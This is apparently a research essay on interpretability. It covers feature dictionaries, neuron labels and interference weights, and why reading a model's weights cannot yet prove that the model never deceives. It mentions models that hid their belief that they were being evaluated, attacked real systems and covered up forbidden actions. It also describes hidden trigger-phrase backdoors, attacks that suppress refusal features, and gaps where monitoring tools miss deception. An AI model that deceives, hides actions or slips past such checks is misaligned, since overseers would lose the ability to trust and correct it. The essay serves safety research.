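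Suppose a model can represent 1,000 topics and 20 ways of deceiving someone. One dictionary could have a feature for each topic and each way of deceiving, which makes 20 features that concern deception. Another could have a feature for each combination, such as "flattery about money", and 20,000 features would then concern deception. An analyst using the second dictionary would have a thousand times as many deception features to find and check, and there is no obvious size at which to stop enlarging a dictionary. At the extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every example in its training data would explain nothing, even though it would reproduce each example perfectly with one active feature.

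Besides splitting, which makes the list longer, a dictionary can show *absorption*, which makes a feature's label misleading. Absorption happens because training rewards dictionaries that use few features at a time. Suppose a layer writes a unit-length direction $\mathbf{u}$ whenever the text is deceptive. When the text falsely reports that a program passed its tests, the layer also writes a second unit-length direction $\mathbf{v}$, at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$. A later action feature reads $\mathbf{u}$ with a strength of 0.5 and ignores $\mathbf{v}$.

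Dictionary A gives each direction its own feature. In dictionary B, the false-report feature writes both directions, $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$, and the deception feature does not activate on false reports. Its encoder vector can achieve this by subtracting the false-report reading from the deception reading. The two dictionaries compare as follows on a false test report.

| On a false test report | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
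|---|---|---|
| Activation of the deception feature | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the false-report feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation, which training penalises | 2 | 1.41 |
| Virtual weight, deception to action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Virtual weight, false report to action | 0 | 0.35 |
| Deception feature's contribution to the action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution of both features together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the layer's output exactly, and B has the lower penalty, so training favours B. An analyst using B could prove that the deception feature never contributes to the action on a false test report. The proof would be correct, but the layer would still activate the action feature just as strongly, through a feature that may be labelled "test results".

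The combined contribution in the last row is the same for both dictionaries because it depends only on what the layer writes. A claim about that total would not depend on the choice of dictionary, but it would no longer be about deception specifically. An analyst could also repeat the check with several dictionaries. Different results would be a useful warning, but all the dictionaries could give the same result and still lack the same rare feature.

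### Using the model's own neurons as the list

Listing the model's own neurons avoids both problems. The list includes every MLP neuron by construction, there is only one such list, and it leaves no reconstruction error. Each direct connection between neurons is also a fixed number, or two fixed numbers in the many recent models where a neuron multiplies two readings together. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

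Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks this was largely a mistake. In 2019 he and Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining messiness to neurons whose roles expand during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

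In preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders mostly learned copies of existing neurons. J Bostock replied there that researchers could then trace circuits in the original network without training transcoders first.

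This would be a large step forward for enumerative safety, though Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. In a model with over a million neurons, even 2% is more than 20,000, any of which could matter to a claim about all inputs. Neurons also outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so the directions they write to must overlap, and the weights between them will include some interference even if each neuron's function is clear.

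A neuron with a clear function may also cover only part of a concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The companion piece to their study found that models store facts in a distributed way, so an analyst looking for "the neuron" for a particular fact might find only one that contributes to it.

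### Labels bring sampling back

An analyst usually labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. The label therefore summarises only a sample of inputs, even if the weights determine how the feature behaves on every input.

The mislabelled addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the label "sums ending in 5", which was wrong about at least 800 of the 10,000 sums the researchers ran. Of those sums, 1,000 end in 5, and only 200 of the 1,000 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Running every sum exposed the mistake, but no comparable set of inputs exists for deception.

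In Olah's example of a subtler error, an image model detects snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it detects dog heads. A researcher who searches the earlier layer for a direction that predicts dog heads will find one, though the model has not yet combined the parts. A direction that predicts deception might similarly consist of cues that often accompany deception, such as villains in fiction or pushy sales talk.

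At one minute per feature, a person would also need about 250 years of full-time work to label the 30 million features of the largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so language models have to write most of the labels. Olah accepted that this might be necessary but worried about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI, since the auditing model might not be trustworthy either.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on how accurate such labels can be. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations from the description well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable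 damage from removing the neuron.

These are good results for understanding what neurons usually do, but the remaining errors matter more for a claim about all inputs. Suppose the 5% error rate also applied to passages that activate a neuron, and the neuron fired in one passage in 1,000. In a million passages, the description would miss about 50 of its 1,000 firings. The descriptions also fit strong activations better than weak ones. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so Tigges and colleagues can reasonably concentrate on the rest. But a proof can't ignore the weak activations, because many of them might push in the same direction on some input.

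The same study found that a model could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions evidently capture something beyond the sample, but the result also means that the corpus did not contain the inputs that activate these neurons most strongly.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Enumerative safety also assumes that everything relevant in the model has a feature. It is now fairly well established that models represent many concepts as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much broader claim that a model represents everything it computes with in this way, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. If that is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

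The inputs that activate a feature may not reveal its role. Some features might be steps in an internal procedure, like the counter a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a loop. The counter has a precise role, but examples of the program's inputs would be a poor guide to it. A feature's role may also vary with context. In small language models, a feature that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural can appear to be about something more specific when an analyst looks only at the texts that activate it most.

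A more serious doubt is whether a model must represent a thing to act on it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that some knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that a system behaves as if it followed a rule that no part of it encodes. When a chess program searches thousands of positions and picks a move, the move's value may be stored somewhere inside it, but the reasons are spread over the whole search. Many animals pursue reproductive success effectively through many separate habits, without representing that goal internally.

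Deception could work in the same way. A model might learn to leave out failed steps, to sound more confident than its evidence allows, and to agree with whoever is asking. Together these habits could systematically mislead users, even though each has an innocent use and no feature represents an aim to mislead. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also argues that a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is dangerous. Its author has since become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still sees large problems with them.

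One answer is that researchers don't need the strong hypothesis to find problems. If a model represents a worrying plan explicitly, a method that detects it is valuable, whatever else the model represents tacitly. This is a good reason to look for features, but it doesn't support a claim that there is nothing left to find.

A better but still incomplete defense of the guarantee is that calculating what reaches the action feature doesn't require labels. The loop counter would have the same fixed connections whether or not anybody understood it, so in principle the analyst needs to know only what the two ends of the pathway mean. This solves the problem of obscure intermediate steps but not that of tacit deception, which has no feature at the start of the pathway.

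Cammarata's results also count somewhat against the loop-counter objection, since he finds that most neurons have functions a person can describe. But even if every neuron in a model had such a function, some of the model's behaviours might still have no corresponding neuron.

Some people doubt the whole approach. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. The comparison is a fair guide to understanding large systems. But weather forecasts can be useful despite occasional errors, while a claim about every input would need more than a higher-level description that is usually right.

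### Where the main research teams stand

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and that developers can discover them only through testing or use. If developers could look inside their models, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has.

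A common argument for this ambition is that a sophisticated deceptive model can produce whatever answers its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda once accepted this argument, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he objects that interpretability doesn't meet the standard it sets for behavioral testing either, because superposition and errors in the best available tools also prevent very confident conclusions. He expects interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several and doubts that any method can provide high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people.

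Nanda made a large exception for the possibility that great numbers of AI systems would do interpretability research. He felt unable to predict what would happen then, and mentioned that they might inspect every feature in detail. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used to study neurons are an early version of this. They make it much less expensive to describe everything on a list, but they can't show that the list or the descriptions are complete.

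In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they can measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being evaluated, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with Rob Wiblin earlier that year, Nanda said his view had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

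Lindsey gives two reasons for the similar change at Anthropic. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less by reading it. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that models don't write out and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

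Some newer tools don't produce a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The method describes activations, which come from running the model on an input, so it can't cover inputs that nobody has run.

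Goodfire, by contrast, has become more hopeful about understanding whole networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### From "this feature does not drive this action" to "the model does not deceive"

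Suppose that somebody does complete the list, labels it correctly and reads every connection. Let $D$ be the set of inputs on which the model deceives someone. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which a listed deception feature helps to trigger a listed action. A perfect analysis of the weights could prove that $F$ is empty. For that to show that the model never deceives, the analyst would also need

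$$D \subseteq F$$

The claim is that whenever the model deceives someone, it must do so through a listed feature and a listed action. The weights can't establish this claim, because it connects a fact about the network to a judgement about what counts as deceiving a person.

Enumerative safety can fail in many ways. Deception may be tacit or consist of saying nothing, in which case there is no action feature to trigger. It may also depend on something outside the network. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a system that follows instructions in a recipe book. An analyst who looked only at the network would find only a tendency to follow the book's instructions.

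An analyst could look for evidence that $D$ lies within $F$ by collecting clear cases of deception and checking whether the listed features were active in them. But in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack examples that they can be reasonably confident are genuine strategic deception. Without such examples, it is hard to test any detector, or a list of deception features, on real deception.

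A developer can avoid part of this problem by leaving the motive out of the claim. For example, "The model never sends a payment that the user has not approved" does not refer to a deception feature, and anyone can check from the text whether a particular case violates it. The analyst would have to account for everything that can lead to a payment, deceptive or not. That is more work than following the connections from a few suspicious features, but the result would not depend on finding and correctly labelling every deception feature.

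## Reading the weights: telling real connections from interference

An analyst with a complete, correctly labelled list of features could compute every virtual weight between them and look for missing connections that rule out a route from deception to a dangerous action. But nearly every feature is connected to nearly every later one, and many of these connections are interference weights, which are accidental by-products of superposition.

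### Why nearly every pair of features has a connection

A virtual weight is a dot product, so it is zero only if the decoder and encoder vectors are exactly at right angles. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. A transcoder has far more features than that, so some of their vectors must overlap, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose there are $n$ features, each of which reads and writes along a single vector of length 1, and put all the dot products between these vectors in an $n \times n$ matrix $G$. The diagonal entries are 1, and ideally all the others would be 0. But the vectors have only $d$ coordinates, so $G$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues (numbers that measure how much a matrix stretches space in particular directions). The eigenvalues add up to $n$, the sum of the diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of the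 squares of all the entries. The sum of squares is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues share the total equally, which gives

$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; d\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{d}$$

The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this, so the squared overlaps between different features total at least $n^2/d - n$. For five features in two dimensions, this minimum is 7.5 spread over 20 entries, or a typical overlap of 0.61, which the pentagon arrangement achieves exactly. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.2. Training can't bring the total below this minimum, and can only change which features overlap and whether the overlap consists of a few large entries or many small ones.

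Real models have more dimensions but also many more features. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. If the dot products among 30 million features were random, about 130 million pairs would have a positive dot product at least five times that size. An analyst who kept only the strongest connections would still keep many accidental ones.

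A negative weight rules out the direct route just as a zero does, and if signs were random, about half of all pairs would have a negative weight. But the analyst usually has several features at each end. With 20 deception features and 10 action features, there are 200 direct weights, and the chance that none is positive would be about one in $10^{60}$. Each pair may also have millions of indirect routes through the features between them. In about half of the two-step routes, both weights would have the same sign, so the route could raise the target. An analyst can therefore seldom use the raw graph to show that no route exists.

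### A toy model with known connections

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the underlying problem *weight superposition*. If two layers both hold their features in superposition, the weights between the features have to overlap too. Finding exactly the right features doesn't solve this, because the model still has to send them all through the same few dimensions.

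They demonstrated the problem, in what they described as a very preliminary note, with the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The earlier work studied how the network arranges its features. Olah and his coauthors instead treated the network as a small circuit with 100 features on each side, in which $U = W^{\top}W$ contains the virtual weights. The ideal circuit for this task connects each feature only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 entries in $U$ are the intended connections and the other 9,900 result from the compression.

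The note gives two definitions of interference. One compares the observed weights with those the circuit would have without compression:

$$U = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}$$

The other definition uses the rise in the network's loss when a single weight is set to zero, written $\Delta L(U_{ij})$. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose compression shrinks a useful weight from 1 to 0.8. Compared with the ideal circuit, the weight contains −0.2 of interference, but under the loss definition it is entirely real, because the network does worse without it. Nobody knows the ideal weights for a language model, so the loss definition is more practical, but its result depends on the inputs used to measure the loss.

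Olah and colleagues also trained the toy network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. An analyst could remove interference if it were always this easy to recognise, or always smaller than the useful weights, but in an earlier one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had useful and interference weights of similar sizes. The researchers reproduced this with a harder toy model, which had to squeeze a random pattern of connections among 128 features through 16 dimensions. In that model, no size cut-off separates useful weights from interference.

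Methods that learn from data can do better. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a method that learns to rank weights by importance, using a 128-by-128 matrix of virtual weights from this kind of toy model. The test set every weight below a chosen rank to zero. At some cut-offs, the reduced network had a lower loss than the complete one. This is good evidence that the interference weights raised the loss on the test data, and that a suitable method can find them in a small network.

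Another experiment by Olah and colleagues matters more for safety. They used two groups of 100 features and arranged the data so that features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because training reduces interference only where it causes errors, and interference between features that never occur together causes none. In a language model, some of the strongest accidental connections may therefore join features that ordinary text never activates together, and these are the connections that ordinary tests would be least likely to reveal.

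*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about sparse autoencoders. The interference a feature receives depends on which other features are active as well as on the angles between them, and large positive and negative contributions can cancel. A small total on normal inputs is poor evidence that the separate connections are weak, because an unusual input might activate only the features whose contributions are positive.

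### Large weights that ordinary text never uses

The first signs of interference in a larger model came from the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for much of their work. They took a feature that promotes the names of games and listed its largest virtual weights. A few of these weights connected it to related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

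To see whether this was typical, they sampled 1,000 features from their graphs for addition problems, spread evenly over the layers, and computed all the connections into and out of them. They then checked which pairs of connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together, so those connections had no effect on that text.

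The researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since the sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. By the rule of three, no joint activations in 150 million tokens puts the rate below about one in 50 million, assuming the tokens are independent. A pair just under that limit would still be active together many times a day in a widely used model. Strong negative weights are harder to interpret, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will never be active at the same time, even though the connection matters.

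### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a one-layer model

A connection can also be active and still make no difference to the output, so *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures how much each connection affects it. The study uses a one-layer model that has learned something about real text. The model has 331 million virtual weights, few enough for Turner and his coauthors to score every one.

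The model's handling of the word ACETYLCHOLINE shows why such measurements are necessary. After "IN", the correct next token is "E". The model scores each possible next token by adding three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention and one from the MLP. The direct contribution is highest for "Mrs", the attention contribution for "ely", and the MLP contribution for "ATION". None of these is right, but "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. An analyst who looked only at the largest weights on any one path would get the wrong answer. The large weight from "IN" to "utions" is also misleading.

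The study scores each virtual weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the outputs with and without the weight.

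The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can have little effect. For example, one weight might be 1, to a token whose probability is one in a million, and another 0.5, to a token whose probability is 10%. When the source is active at strength 1, the formula gives about 0.0000005 for the larger weight and 0.011 for the smaller, which is more than 20,000 times as much. But if some unusual text raised the unlikely token's probability to 50%, the formula would give 0.125 for the larger weight on that text, even though the weight itself hadn't changed.

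*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if token $j$ really does come next and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is negative, since raising one token's score takes probability away from all the others. The second term compensates when the promoted token is correct. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term is always zero for that weight, and it makes the prediction slightly worse every time it has any effect. According to Turner and his coauthors, this is the first demonstration of such a weight in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

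Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and to the East Asian full stop, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective or harmful. Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

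Turner and colleagues next removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. They express the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | about 99 million | 0.01 |
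| 15% | about 50 million | 0.07 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 8.32, and the trained model's is 3.38, so a rise of 0.01 reverses only about 0.2% of that improvement. Most of the expanded graph is therefore unnecessary for predicting ordinary text. There could still be serious failures despite the small average rise. The average would also rise by 0.01 if the loss rose by 10 nats on one token in 1,000 and stayed the same on the rest, and the model's probability for each affected token would then fall by a factor of more than 20,000.

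Even the reduced graph is far too large to read. It has 99 million weights, about 34 times as many as the original model's 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the full graph's weights, roughly the original number, the model performed much worse. A better score for ranking weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. An estimated 2.4% of the full graph, or about 8 million weights, provides 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6%, or about 45 million, provides 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they may be wrong for removing many at once.

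The researchers suspect that the graph remains dense because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose 500 French word endings each make the same 500 French tokens more likely. Connecting every ending directly to every token takes 250,000 weights, all of them helpful. Connecting them through a single "French" unit takes 1,000. If a better set of units exists, most of the connections between those units might be removable, but nobody has found such a set for this model. Some of its transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and each of its four attention heads probably performs several functions.

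### Readability costs coverage

Scoring every weight by its effect on the output is too expensive for a large model. Even in the tiny one, the researchers could afford to measure the helpfulness of only a sample for some kinds of connection. For larger models there are cheaper corrections, which multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues describe two of them. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) is

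$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the source feature, $a_j$ is that of the target, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct contribution from the source while the target is active, counting all other tokens as zero. Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so the *target-weighted* version (TWERA) gives more weight to the tokens on which the target is strongly active:

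$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense, and many of the unrelated concepts disappeared.

An invented example shows what the corrections do to four connections. In each case the target feature is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens.

| Connection | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
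|---|---|---|---|
| Source has strength 2 whenever the target is active | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Source has strength 20 whenever the target is active | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Source and target are never active together, by chance | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Source always switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two connections get the same scores although one weight is ten times the other. In the 18-layer model, many extremely small virtual weights also had high TWERA values. The correction therefore removes large accidental weights but also promotes small ones based on the data. For this reason, *Circuit Insights* notes that TWERA can differ greatly from the transcoder's own weights and is not reliable as a purely weight-based method.

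The third connection is the kind of risk that a claim about all inputs has to exclude. Its weight is the largest in the table, and it would have a strong effect on any text that activated the source. Both corrections score it exactly zero because no such effect occurred in the sample. If an analyst then deletes it from the graph and reports that the source never drives the target, the argument is circular, because it depends on the two features never being active together on any input, which is close to what the analyst set out to prove.

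The fourth connection shows why the corrections also lose inhibition. If one feature completely suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero. The more reliable the suppression, the less of it appears in the scores. This is a serious loss for safety work, because a model's refusal to help with something dangerous may depend on one feature suppressing another, and an attack may work by suppressing the feature that triggers the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filtering by co-occurrence will miss such weights, and they had no general method for finding them.

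Turner and colleagues partly repair this. For weights that lead to a feature, they compute the feature's activation with and without the connection, including whether it would cross its threshold:

$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w)$$

Here $f$ is the target feature's activation and $f_{\text{pre}}$ is its input. If a negative weight is holding the feature below its threshold, removing the weight switches the feature on, and $\Delta f$ is the difference in activation. The score can therefore detect inhibition, but only on sampled text where the feature would have fired without that weight.

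The raw weights apply to every input, but they connect almost everything to almost everything, so they rarely show that a pathway is absent. Corrections based on data produce a readable graph, but it describes only a sample of inputs. Training for sparse connections might reduce this problem in future models. For an existing model, the main exception is a set of inputs small enough to run in full, such as the 10,000 addition problems. Running them all establishes which features are never active together on any input in the set, so the corrected graph describes the whole set rather than a sample.

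### Whether interference matters for alignment

Olah and colleagues suggest that someone worried about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, might be able to ignore interference weights and study only the useful ones. Interference weights are real connections, but training did not produce them for any benefit, and the loss would be no worse without them.

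A plan to deceive a user over many steps requires many connections that work together, and accidental weights are unlikely to combine into a competent plan. An accidental link from a deception feature to an action would more likely cause an isolated mistake. If training did produce a deceptive strategy, it probably did so because the strategy improved the model's performance, so the connections behind it should be among the useful ones. In the one-layer model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each kind of connection the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Across the sampled weights, the combined helpfulness of the helpful ones was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones.

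But the argument depends on being able to tell which weights are useful, and average loss is a poor test for rare behaviour. Suppose a connection improves the model's prediction by 5 nats, but only on one token in a billion, perhaps because it responds to a secret trigger phrase. Its average helpfulness would be 0.000000005 nats per token, about a third of what each virtual weight would get if the one-layer model's whole improvement over random guessing were divided equally among them. The helpfulness measurements used a billion tokens, so the trigger would probably appear about once, if at all. A deliberate mechanism like this could easily be mistaken for interference.

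The choice of loss also matters. Turner and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text like its training data. Companies train their chat models further by rewarding behaviour that people or automatic graders prefer, and a connection that helps a model earn those rewards may not help it predict ordinary text. An analyst would have to repeat the measurement with the later training objective, and rare cases would still be a concern.

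Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference, or that it at least matters much less than the useful weights, but they write, "We're not fully convinced of it at this point!" They also think this question may determine whether it is possible to understand a whole model from its weights.

Whether the suggestion works depends on the safety claim. If the claim is that training has not built a pathway from deception to a dangerous action, the useful weights are the right ones to examine, if the analyst can identify them. But if the claim is that no input can activate the pathway, accidental weights matter just as much, because an attacker could find a strange string of tokens that triggers the action through them.

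### Interference and adversarial examples

There is some direct evidence that attackers can use accidental connections, mostly from research on adversarial examples. These are inputs with changes that a person would hardly notice but that cause a neural network to make a mistake. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes, but they hesitated to draw conclusions about real models.

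The proposed mechanism follows from the overlaps between features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$, when each feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, as

$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

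On normal inputs few features are active, so the sum is small. But an attacker can look for inputs that "activate features in combinations natural data never produces". If feature directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, 100 randomly chosen features, each at strength 1, would typically change the reading of another feature by about 0.16, because most of their effects cancel. At the same strength, the 100 features with the largest positive overlaps out of 30 million would each add about 0.07 or more, for a total of at least 7. There may be no text that activates all 100, but we can't rule that text out from the weights alone.

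Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and varied how often the features were active, which changes the amount of superposition. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, except for one notable dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from attacked inputs, reduced superposition. Networks without this training had about twice as much average interference between features.

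Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, an image classifier in which they could not control superposition directly. Sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351. A safety argument that relied on the usual number of active features would have failed on those images.

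The most specific evidence comes from networks whose interference is visible in the weights. Stevinson and colleagues built small classifiers with a layer that had fewer dimensions than there were classes, and predicted from the weights which input change would most efficiently turn one class into another. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random changes scored about 0). When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

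The same pattern appeared, less cleanly, in vision transformers, a type of image model. An attack that made one of these models mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. With ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, predictions made from the final layer's weights alone had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects on the other classes. So the accidental part of the graph, which an analyst might want to delete to make the rest readable, can help predict how an attack will work.

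Adversarial examples also have proposed explanations other than superposition. In an influential 2019 paper, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks exploit patterns that do predict the right answer in normal data but that small changes can easily destroy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by constructing attacks that work without exploiting any such pattern. Both kinds of attack evidently exist, and they would look different in the weights. A fragile but useful pattern would appear among the helpful connections, so removing interference would not remove that vulnerability.

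In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combines the two explanations. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to pack into the same space. This suggests that superposition may fall because the network abandons fragile features. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the network could lose little by dropping the weak ones, which made this outcome easy to obtain.

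An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues partly answers another objection, that a network with more features gives an attacker more to manipulate and so might be more vulnerable even if the overlaps did no harm. They forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs, although the attacker had the same access to them. This suggests that the overlap itself matters, at least in the toy setting.

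None of these experiments involved a language model, where attackers have to choose whole tokens and can't slightly adjust each number in the input. The evidence that accidental connections cause failures in language models is therefore indirect. But a safety claim about every input needs more than a lack of proof that attackers can exploit accidental connections. Reducing interference wouldn't be enough to support such a claim. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their ten-class image model ten dimensions, the overlaps became much smaller and the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

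## Accounting for attention and normalization

Even without interference, a map of virtual weights would show only part of how one feature can affect another, because it omits effects that pass between token positions through attention. Feature $i$'s effect on feature $j$ through a head also has a fixed factor, $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot (W_O W_V\,\mathbf{d}_i)$, but the attention pattern scales it. If the factor is 5 and feature $i$ is active at strength 1, the contribution is 5 when the head attends only to that feature's position and 0 when it attends only elsewhere.

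Attribution graphs avoid this by freezing attention at the patterns observed on one prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that what the heads copy and what the transcoders compute then form a strictly linear system, but only for the given input. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the direct effects in such a graph are exact but omit the features' effects on the attention patterns.

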